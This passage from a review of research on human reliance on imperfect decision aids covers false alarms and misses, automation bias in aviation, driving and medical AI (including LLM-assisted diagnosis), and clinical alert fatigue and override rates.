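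The experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues avoids this problem. Students searched blurred images for the digit 3, and a red or green cue appeared before every image, so neither cue interrupted more than the other. After each trial, students learned whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues held the negative predictive value (NPV) at 90% and gave different groups a positive predictive value (PPV) of 75% or 95%. For two other groups, they held the PPV at 90% and set the NPV at 75% or 95%. They measured how far each cue moved a student's threshold from where it was without cues.

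Changing how often green cues were right (the NPV) had no significant effect on how students responded to red cues. But changing how often red cues were right (the PPV) did affect how they responded to green ones. Students relied on green cues when the PPV was 95% and did not rely on them at all when it was 75%, although green cues were right 90% of the time in both groups. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, report the same asymmetry for thresholds and response times, but not for students' stated confidence. Meyer et al. call reliance (on green cues) and compliance (with red cues) "separate, but related, forms of trust". With about 15 students per group, the experiment could have failed to detect a small effect of the NPV on compliance. Its evidence that false alarms weaken reliance is therefore stronger than its evidence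 that misses do not affect compliance.

Both kinds of error were equally visible here, so the result also counts against the simplest version of the idea that people notice false alarms more. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may still pay more attention to events that come with a warning. Alternatively, people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm, and so stop relying on silence as soon as they have any reason to doubt the aid.

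People may also form a single opinion of a whole system. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 participants monitored two gauges, each with an aid of different reliability. Participants seemed to form one overall impression of the system's reliability rather than judge each aid separately. If people judge two aids together, they could easily do the same with one aid's alerts and its silence.

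### Student pilots who did better with more false alarms

Student pilots in experiments by Wickens and Colcombe did better with an aid that made 16 false alarms and 4 misses than with one that made 10 of each, although the evidence so far makes false alarms look like the worse error. Each experiment had 12 pilots. A new aircraft appeared on their traffic display every ten seconds, and any that would come within three miles counted as a conflict. The instructions gave slightly more weight to keeping a cursor on its target than to watching for traffic, because flying the aircraft comes first.

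Tracking error fell from 274 with the balanced aid to 245 with the aid that raised more false alarms. The model predicts this if pilots felt less need to watch the traffic display when the aid was silent. The cry-wolf effect was mild. Average response times did not differ significantly between the experiments, though pilots with more false alarms were about a second slower when tracking was easy. Wickens and Colcombe suspect that this delay helped, because a conflict becomes easier to judge as the aircraft get closer. They also compared how quickly pilots responded to conflicts the aid caught and to conflicts it missed. By that measure, lowering the threshold of a simple on-off alert increased both reliance and compliance, although the model predicts that compliance would fall.

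The predictive values explain some of the contrast with Dixon and colleagues' results. Lowering the threshold reduced the PPV only from 78% to about 70% and raised the NPV from 71% to more than 80%. Pilots therefore lost little confidence in the alerts and had better reason to trust that nothing was wrong when there was no alert. The false-alarm-prone aid in Dixon and colleagues' experiment had a PPV of only 56%. Even a ratio as high as four false alarms to each miss is little help in judging how far to trust an alert unless people also know how many alerts are true.

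The comparison is between two separate experiments with different pilots, so some of the improvement may come from differences between the groups. Neither experiment included pilots working without an aid, so the results can't show whether either aid was better than having no aid.

Wickens and Colcombe also tested whether a spoken alert works better than a coloured border around the display. With the balanced aid, spoken alerts raised the pilots' d′ from 1.37 to 2.14 without harming their tracking. When the aid gave more false alarms, the advantage nearly disappeared (3.41 compared with 3.34), and tracking was slightly worse with spoken alerts, which are hard to ignore even when they are wrong.

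Finally, Wickens and Colcombe added a third alert level. An amber border or the words "traffic traffic" marked aircraft that would pass three or four miles away, near the boundary between a conflict and a safe pass. They expected pilots to stay focused on tracking unless the aid gave its most serious alert. The third level did not improve speed or accuracy overall. With the balanced aid, tracking error rose from 265 to 282, mostly when the alerts were visual. With more false alarms, accuracy fell when tracking was difficult. One likely reason is that the middle level covered the hardest cases, so pilots who received it still had to study the display.

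### Hazard warnings for drivers

Collision warnings in cars involve the same trade-off. Earlier warnings give the driver more time, but more of them will be false because they depend on predicting events that may never happen. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, used one- to five-second clips of real dashcam footage to test how drivers cope with warnings that are mistimed, missing or false.

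In their first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and 46 drivers had to indicate as fast as possible whether it was on the left or the right. A beep sounded half a second or a quarter of a second before the hazard began, as it began, or a tenth of a second after. A fifth of the clips had no beep. Drivers responded faster with a beep at any of these times, and by roughly 400 milliseconds with the earliest beeps. Accuracy stayed above 90%, though it was about three percentage points lower with the earliest beeps. Leaving out a fifth of the beeps did no measurable harm, since drivers were no slower on those clips than in a block of clips with no beeps at all.

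The second experiment added false alarms. Only half of the clips contained a hazard, and 48 new drivers heard beeps that were right 80% of the time in one group and 50% in the other. When a hazard was on screen, neither group was significantly faster or more accurate with beeps than without, and a statistical test favoured the conclusion that the beeps had no effect. False beeps did change how fast drivers reported that a clip was safe, so the drivers were still hearing them.

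Song and Wolfe conclude that drivers tolerate mistimed and missing warnings much better than false ones. The comparison is imperfect, because hazards were also less common in the second experiment and the task changed from locating a hazard to deciding whether there was one. Average response times rose from about 0.3 to 1.7 seconds. Drivers were also 93% accurate, so the beeps could not have improved accuracy much. A driver looking at their phone might benefit from a warning that an attentive driver can safely ignore.

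Some studies in driving simulators have found that warnings with a false-alarm rate above 20% still speed up braking. Song and Wolfe suggest two reasons why their own results differed. First, several of the simulator studies in which drivers tolerated false alarms had no more than eight in a session, while Song and Wolfe's drivers heard at least 20. Second, drivers in a continuous simulated journey may regard a false alarm as merely unnecessary when they can see why the car gave it, such as when a pedestrian steps towards the kerb and stops. Song and Wolfe cite several studies in which such warnings reduced compliance less than warnings with no visible cause.

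### Is an aid below 70% reliability worse than none?

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid, and designers still quote that estimate. Wickens and Colcombe put the figure at around 75%, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.35.

Rein and colleagues explain how Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an aid must be to improve performance. Wickens and Dixon collected 16 studies in which people had an imperfect aid, could see the raw data, and knew that the aid made mistakes. These studies gave 35 comparisons with unaided performance. Comparisons scored 1 if the aid made performance significantly better, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few scored 2 or −2. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

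This scoring treats a tiny but significant effect in a large study the same as a huge effect in a small one. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with effect sizes, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line crossed zero at 65% reliability, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results. They found no dependable link between an aid's PPV and how much it helped.

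More damagingly, they found that an aid made performance worse in only two of the 12 studies: the drone experiments by Dixon and Wickens and the tracking experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without them, the line never crosses zero, so the estimate depends heavily on data from busy people in one kind of simulator.

Other aids in the data were useful at or below the supposed cut-off. In one visual search task, an aid that was 67% reliable produced very large improvements. In another, an aid that was 75% reliable but had a PPV of only 23% also helped. Participants in both tasks had nothing else to do, so they could check every suggestion. Certified air traffic controllers, who had several tasks at once, gained almost nothing from an aid that was 67% reliable and a moderate amount from one that was 75% reliable.

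A single percentage also cannot work as a standard because it depends on which cases count. Rein and colleagues wanted to know whether a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. The program passed the 65% mark if they credited it for every pair of aircraft it correctly left unflagged, and failed if they did not. The hospital's tool would easily pass either threshold, mainly because most scans are healthy.

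An unreliable aid may help operators detect problems without freeing their attention for other work. In *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey gave 65 engineering students three tasks in a flight simulation, one of which was watching gauges for malfunctions. Four groups had aids with reliabilities between 69% and 94%, which missed some malfunctions but gave no false alarms. A fifth group had no aid. Every aided group detected more malfunctions than the unaided one. But students with the least reliable aid looked at the gauges as much as the unaided students did, and their initial lead over them in the tracking task disappeared during the half-hour session.

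People seem to keep using an aid that worsens their performance even when they know it is unreliable. People in the studies behind the 70% estimate knew that their aids made mistakes. In the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, students with the two least reliable aids estimated the aids' reliability to within three percentage points, at 67% and 72% when the true values were 69% and 75%.

Workload is a better explanation. In the eye-tracking study, every group caught every failure when the pilots were not busy. When they were inspecting a target, pilots with no aid caught 92% of failures, but pilots with the miss-prone aid caught 58%. Pilots with no aid knew that they had to find failures themselves. Those with an aid could rely on it to watch the gauges, and were probably most tempted to do so when they were busiest. Checking an alarm also takes effort. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues,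 the students who agreed with a third of the false alarms could have checked the gauge, but that meant doing mental arithmetic while tracking a moving target.

### Why the results differ

The experiments consistently show that false alarms can slow or weaken responses to alerts, and that missed events can make people watch raw data and give less attention to other work. Results conflict on whether false alarms also make people less likely to trust that all is well when there is no alert, and on which error does more harm overall. Differences between the tasks explain much of this conflict.

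Workload seems to matter most. A person with time to spare can investigate a false alarm and return to work with little loss, and can also watch for missed events. A busy person has to neglect something, depending on their priorities. In the eye-tracking study, pilots maintained their performance on the main task, flying to the target, but did worse at searching and monitoring the gauges. An experiment that measured only the main task would have found no harm from either false alarms or misses.

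The difficulty of reading the raw data also affects how much harm each error does. Dixon and Wickens used gauges that people could read at a glance, and found only weak signs that false alarms reduced reliance. Dixon and colleagues used a gauge that was harder to read and found a much clearer effect. Song and Wolfe's drivers could see the road so well that they hardly needed the warnings. If operators have no raw data, they can only obey an alert or ignore it, and even a small fall in the PPV could make a sensible person switch from always obeying alerts to always ignoring them.

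Wickens and Colcombe cite research by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, who found that people lose trust in an aid when it fails at something they find easy themselves. A clinician may forgive a tool for flagging a bright calcium deposit that looks like blood, but not for flagging a scan that any student would call normal. Clinicians could therefore comply with two tools at different rates even if the tools have the same PPV, depending on which healthy scans each one flags.

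Laboratory feedback also makes misses much easier to notice than they are at work. In the eye-tracking study the screen flashed red when a pilot overlooked a failure, and in several other experiments people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In a hospital, the first sign of a missed bleed may be the patient's return days later, perhaps to a different doctor.

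## Errors when the aid is silent and errors when it gives wrong advice

Skitka's report to NASA describes an experiment that measured omission errors by comparing people with and without an aid on the same events. The aid also gave some wrong directives, so the experiment measured commission errors in the same people.

### Eighty students, with and without an aid

Eighty undergraduates completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Over the eight flights, 100 events required a button press. Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do.

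The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and on another six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. It was therefore 94% reliable both at announcing events and in its directives. The students knew that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that their gauges and map were always accurate.

| | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
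| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | (none given) |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. This measure was lenient, because pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing. The aid's six wrong directives led to more errors. Only one of the 39 aided students in the analysis resisted all of them, and nine followed every one.

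Yet the aided students did better overall. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, they gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided students. They lost about two on the events it missed and about four on the wrong directives, for a net gain of five. (The published totals add up only if unaided students get full marks on the six events where the aid gave wrong directives. They probably made some mistakes there too, so the real gain may be slightly larger.)

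Anyone deciding whether to use such an aid needs to know the number of omission errors, the total number of errors, and how serious each error is. The omission errors alone would make the aid look harmful, and the total alone would hide errors that hardly occurred without the aid. The total also counts every event equally. If the events the aid got wrong mattered, on average, more than about 1.8 times as much as those it got right, the students would have been better off without it. That could easily happen outside the laboratory, because, as Skitka points out, designers cannot program an aid for every contingency, and an unforeseen situation may well be dangerous.

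Unaided students noticed 97% of the events that the aid would have missed, but responded correctly to only 82% of the ordinary events. This gap, which comes partly from the lenient scoring, suggests that students without an aid usually saw that something had happened but sometimes pressed the wrong button. Much of the aid's benefit therefore probably came from telling students which button to press. Its wrong directives did so much harm because they also told students which button to press.

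The students made errors even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% on average when it was actually 94%. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. Those who thought the aid often gave wrong directives followed fewer of them. However, students gave these estimates after the flights, and those who had been checking the gauges would have caught, and therefore remembered, more wrong directives.

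### Did people fail to look, or look and discount what they saw?

Omission errors are fairly easy to explain, since a student who expects an announcement stops watching the gauges. A commission error could happen because the student obeys the directive without looking at the gauge, or because the student looks, sees that the gauge is normal, and believes the aid anyway. Making the gauges more prominent could help a student who does not look, but would do little for one who discounts what they show. Skitka thought this discounting would be very difficult, if not impossible, to correct.

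Skitka tested the two explanations with written scenarios that described both sources of information, so nobody could miss either source by failing to look. In one scenario, 70 students imagined they were flying a twin-engine airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off. The gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges.

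Most students followed the more reliable source, whether that was the gauges or the computer, and when both were equally reliable they showed no significant preference. The average was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). Students did not side with the computer more often than its reliability justified, as they should have if people discount gauges. But one cluster of students sided with the computer in about a third of their choices, and another in about two thirds.

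Two more scenarios, about an overheating car engine and an overheating nuclear reactor, averaged −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to check. If so, commission errors have much the same cause as omission errors.

The evidence for this is indirect, because Skitka did not record where the students in the flight experiment looked. Real operators are also rarely told how reliable each source is, and people may discount evidence more readily when they have to judge its quality themselves. But the students knew that their gauges were never wrong, so it is hard to believe that most of them saw a clear contradiction and still sided with the aid.

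In the car and reactor scenarios, when one source recommended an action and the other indicated that nothing was wrong, students also tended to follow the one recommending action. They shut down the reactor in about 68% of cases when the computer recommended it and 69% when the gauges did. The aid in the flight experiment also recommended actions, so some of the students' commission errors there may reflect a preference for acting rather than special trust in the aid.

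Skitka calls this an action bias and considers it less than rational when the source recommending action is the less reliable one. Some of it looks sensible, though, because acting is worthwhile when the probability of a problem exceeds C/(B + C), where B is the harm that acting would prevent and C is the harm done by acting needlessly. Suppose that an 80% reliable computer reports that a reactor is overheating, 90% reliable gauges show nothing wrong, their errors are independent, and overheating was as likely as not beforehand. The probability that the reactor is overheating is then 31%, so shutting it down is worthwhile if B is more than 2.25 times C. A release of radioactivity would easily be that much worse than a few hours without electricity.

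The students' choices partly followed this logic. They favoured a shutdown more strongly when an overheating reactor could endanger the public. In the car scenario, they preferred to pull over in a safe neighbourhood but showed no such preference in a dangerous one. An operator who acts on a doubtful warning may therefore have weighed the consequences. Counting commission errors doesn't distinguish that operator from one who never looked at the gauges.

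### Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional account

Researchers had usually studied complacency, the poor monitoring of automation that seems to be working, separately from automation bias. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey explained both in terms of attention.

When an aid is usually right, an operator with several tasks can look at the raw data less often and spend the time on something else. This shift of attention can lead to an omission error when the aid misses a problem, because the operator is not looking at the instrument that would show it. It can also lead to a commission error when the aid gives a wrong directive, because the operator acts without making the check that would expose the mistake.

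This fits both Skitka's conclusion that people fail to check and the eye-tracking study, in which drone pilots looked at the gauges less with a perfect aid than with no aid. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias, like complacency, affects experts too and persists despite simple practice or training.

The account applies best to people with competing tasks, and it does not obviously explain why someone with plenty of time would accept bad advice. It is also hard to test, because people can look at something without attending to it. If an operator looks at a gauge and still obeys a wrong directive, researchers could conclude either that the operator discounted the gauge or that the operator never took it in. Even Skitka's results support the account only partly. Students with the aid tracked the target no better and found the work no easier than students without it, so if they took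 attention away from the gauges, it did not measurably help them elsewhere.

### What happens with medical AI

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) offers recent evidence on omission errors in mammography. The researchers tracked the eyes of ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, then the same ones six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed and 14 healthy cases that it wrongly flagged.

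Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader caught 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The median reader correctly cleared 21% of the wrongly flagged cases without the AI and 39% with it, so false flags did not cause similar harm.

Every reader did the unaided round first, so both changes could come from readers being less willing to recall women for further tests in the second round. But Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that visual search changed only when the AI was wrong. If readers had simply been less thorough the second time, their eye movements should have changed on the other cases too.

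On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. This difference seems too small to explain a fall of 32 percentage points in detection. Some readers may have looked at a lesion without registering it. Others may have noticed it but discounted it because the AI hadn't marked it. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers want vendors to choose thresholds that minimise missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false flags. The researchers also want to avoid adding prompts, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more. Vendors can't achieve both just by moving the threshold.

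Wrong advice can also mislead experienced readers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

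*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so even they misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

Language models can give a whole diagnosis, which takes longer to check than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in which Qazi and colleagues tested how physicians handle wrong diagnoses. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations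 from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. These averages cover all six cases, but only three had flawed recommendations, so the effect on those three was probably about twice as large. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians given flawed recommendations still diagnosed roughly 62% of the affected cases correctly, so they were often misled but more often avoided or corrected the wrong diagnosis.

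Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group. The trial therefore shows that physicians with AI training can still be misled, but not whether the training made them less vulnerable. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, the results depend less on the model's age than they would if the trial had tested mistakes the model made on its own.

### When the contrary evidence is on the screen

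Physicians in the vignette trial had to look for evidence against the AI, whereas *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gave physicians that evidence directly. In two experiments with 105 and 118 people who said they worked as doctors, participants treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. Participants decided whether to give each patient the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

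The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct ratings were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Low sensitivity" |
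|---|---|---|
| **Drug that works equally for all** | | |
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Rated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| **Drug that does nothing** | | |
| Patients given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians followed the labels in both experiments, and in the second they also came to believe that a useless drug worked. They had no competing task, and the screen showed every recovery, so the attentional account does not explain this result well.

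The physicians' own decisions made it harder for them to notice that the drug did nothing. In the second experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 recover. To judge the drug's effect, physicians needed to compare these patients with untreated ones, but they left only six or seven of that group untreated. Among the patients labelled as having low sensitivity, they saw only about eight recover after taking the drug. A physician who remembered the number of recoveries rather than the rate would think that the AI had classified the patients correctly.

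Vinas and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Physicians who gave the drug to more "low sensitivity" patients rated it as more effective for those patients, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.57 in the two experiments. These correlations suggest a source of error that Skitka's two explanations leave out, in which people consider all the evidence but still draw the wrong conclusion because they followed the aid when deciding what evidence to collect. The correlations do not prove, however, that giving the drug more often caused the higher ratings.

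Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, because the participants knew nothing about the disease or the drug and nobody told them that the AI was experimental. In ordinary practice, doctors have good reason to follow an established classification unless they have strong evidence against it. That could justify deferring to the AI at first, but it justifies the ratings after 60 patients less well, particularly for a drug that made no difference.

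### Is it a bias towards machines?

People also make mistakes when a colleague or a textbook gives them wrong information, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be the ordinary effect of bad advice. Dratsch and colleagues define automation bias as a propensity to favour suggestions from automated systems, which implies a comparison with suggestions from other sources. But their experiment, like the trial by Qazi and colleagues, compared right and wrong suggestions from a single supposed AI. Neither study can show whether the physicians would have trusted a human adviser less.

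In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each diagnose eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the physicians were told it came from an AI and the others were told it came from an experienced radiologist.

Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy among both radiologists and physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Of the internal and emergency physicians, 42% gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, compared with 28% of radiologists. Labeling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated advice with that label as lower in quality, but they followed it about as much. The label may still have a small effect, since the result for internal and emergency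 physicians was fairly close to statistical significance (p = 0.08).

Other results count against a general preference for machines. Vinas and colleagues found that neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this AI's reliability affected how often they gave the drug. Their earlier study of the general public found the same pattern without presenting the classification as the work of an AI. Sánchez also describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Physicians with access should have scored much higher if they had deferred to the model.

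To separate the two effects, an experiment would need at least three groups working on the same cases: one with no advice, one with wrong advice from a supposed human expert, and one with the same wrong advice from a supposed AI. The difference in accuracy between the first two groups would show the ordinary effect of wrong information, and any further drop in the AI group would show a bias towards machines. *Do as AI say* compared the labels but had no group without advice, while Skitka's experiment had an unaided group but no human adviser.

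People can make an omission error without accepting a false statement, so the effect of an aid's silence has to be tested separately. Skitka and Taib and colleagues compared a silent aid with no aid. To show that people trust a machine's silence in particular, a study would have to compare it with a person's silence, such as that of a colleague who had examined the same mammogram first and marked nothing.

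For a hospital, the timing of advice may matter more than its source. Physicians usually ask a colleague for advice after reviewing a case themselves, whereas an AI can present its answer first (Gaube et al., 2021). Even if physicians are as likely to follow wrong advice from a colleague as from an AI, an AI that comments on every case before they have formed an opinion gives them many more chances to be misled.

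## How repeated alerts and approval requests lose their effect

When a decision aid comments on every case, people usually respond less to its messages over time. Hospitals call this decline alert fatigue, but the term has more than one definition. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, quotes a definition in which physicians respond less and less to one type of alert as they keep seeing it. *On the alert*, a report on a European workshop, defines it as the mental state that results when alerts take too much time and energy. Either problem can occur without the other, since a doctor with plenty of time can still stop responding to a familiar alert, and a doctor who gets ten unfamiliar alerts at once can run out of time to deal with them.

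Doctors may also have learned from experience that the next alert is probably safe to ignore, and they may be right. A redesigned alert might regain the attention of a doctor who has stopped noticing the old one, but it won't give a busy doctor more time or make a false alert worth reading.

### Habituation, overload and expectation

Habituation is a decline in response to a repeated stimulus. It occurs in animals as well as people, and it doesn't require a judgment about whether the stimulus matters. The response partly returns after a pause, and it also returns if the stimulus changes. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes rats that could switch on a light at the front of their chamber and did so less and less over half an hour. When the light moved to the rear, they responded more than they had at the start, so fatigue alone couldn't explain the decline.

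Computer users habituate to security warnings in much the same way. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed phone users for three weeks and found that they heeded permission warnings less and less. The decline was much smaller for users whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018) quotes an earlier paper by the same group, which found that attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to offset the decline over a working week.

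Overload depends on how many messages need attention in the same few minutes. A clinician might handle any one of ten alerts properly if it came alone.

Expectation is a judgement about how useful the next message will be. When real problems are rare, most alerts are false, and people who notice this sensibly pay less attention to each one. One clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* denied being fatigued: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". Relying on such an expectation is a mistake when it is wrong, or when checking would take little effort compared with the harm it might prevent.

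To tell the three processes apart, researchers would have to change one thing at a time.

| Change | If habituation is the cause | If overload is the cause | If expectation is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same message, new appearance | Response recovers | No change | Little lasting change |
| A few days without the message | Response partly recovers | No lasting change | Little change |
| Fewer other messages at the same time | Little change | Response improves | Little change |
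| Same number of messages, more of them true | Little change | Little change | Response improves |

A test of an alert's new appearance needs to run for several weeks, because people may at first mistake the alert for a new kind of message whose track record they don't yet know. Hospital logs seldom show whether clinicians respond less because they are overloaded or because they expect alerts to be useless. Adding a useless alert both increases the number of messages and lowers the share worth reading, so clinicians would respond less under either explanation.

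### What hospital records can separate

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested whether overload or habituation, which they call desensitization, better explains alert fatigue. They used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 alerts about drug allergies and interactions. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

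Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Acceptance fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. To look for habituation, they also followed six new reminders from their launch and found no general decline in acceptance. Only a flu vaccine reminder had an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

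Ancker and colleagues concluded that the records fit overload and not desensitization, but their case against habituation is weaker than it looks. If the response to a warning drops at the second exposure, monthly averages could miss most of the decline. The six new reminders were also added to a system that already sent the typical clinician more than 4,000 reminders a year, so clinicians may have learned to ignore the format before any of the six appeared.

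The finding about repeats also has another explanation. Ancker and colleagues counted repeats as a source of overload, but a clinician who has already rejected an alert for a patient knows what the next one will say. When clinicians overrode the first drug alert for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats. When they accepted the first, they overrode 58.4%. That looks more like a settled judgement about the patient than a shortage of time. (A later review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, cites this study in support of treating alert fatigue as one "unified construct", although Ancker and colleagues had set out to pull two explanations apart.)

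Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, followed a single alert from the day a Singapore hospital introduced it. The alert reminded physicians to consider whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. It reappeared every time a physician opened the patient's record, until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it. Over 20 months, 1,152 physicians saw the alert 66,049 times. They dismissed it 91% of the time, usually within three seconds. Physicians spent an average of 5.9 seconds on the alert the first time they saw it and 2.4 seconds the sixtieth time.

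Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to habit, in which the click itself becomes automatic. They represent the strength of a habit as a number H between 0 and 1, which changes after each alert:

new H = H + α(a − H)

Here a is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast the habit forms. With α at 0.05, H rises from 0 to about 0.51 for a physician who dismisses the first 14 alerts in a row. Physicians with a higher H were more likely to dismiss the next alert, even after Wang and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between physicians.

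But H is just a weighted average of what the physician did before, and a good reason for dismissing an alert can last as long as a habit. If a patient still needs the catheter, the right answer on Tuesday is probably the same as on Monday. A faster response is also what one would expect from somebody who has read the same text 59 times. What speaks for habit is that physicians could have stopped the repeats by giving a reason once, and mostly didn't. (Some may have felt that the decision belonged to a colleague.)

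### Why a high override rate does not prove poor oversight

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts. In many of these studies, pharmacists or physicians read patients' charts to judge whether the overrides were appropriate.

| Alert about | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
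|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The override rate alone can be misleading, because clinicians who override more alerts may also have a larger share of appropriate overrides. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that intensive care staff override about 90% of interaction alerts and that 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers overrode 78% of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, but reviewers judged only 29% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate.

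Some alerts leave a careful reader with little to do except override them. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts for 20 medications and found that only 28 of them, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. (The researchers chose medications whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the figure is probably lower than for all alerts.)

Suppose that 70 of 1,000 alerts deserve action. A pharmacist who reads them all and acts on exactly those 70 has an override rate of 93%. A colleague who accepts 70 at random and dismisses the rest has the same rate, but acts on only about five of the alerts that matter. To tell the two apart, a hospital has to know which alerts deserved action and how many of those each person acted on.

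A high share of appropriate overrides doesn't show that physicians are reading the alerts either. If nearly all alerts are irrelevant, a physician who dismisses every one without reading it will be right nearly every time, but will miss the relevant ones.

Overrides can still harm patients. In all five studies in the review by Poly and colleagues that examined harm from drugs, harm was more common after inappropriate overrides. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that US clinicians dismissed 57.6 million alerts about possible drug harm in 2014. By that estimate, about nine in ten dismissals were appropriate, but the other 5.5 million or so led to roughly 196,600 cases of harm.

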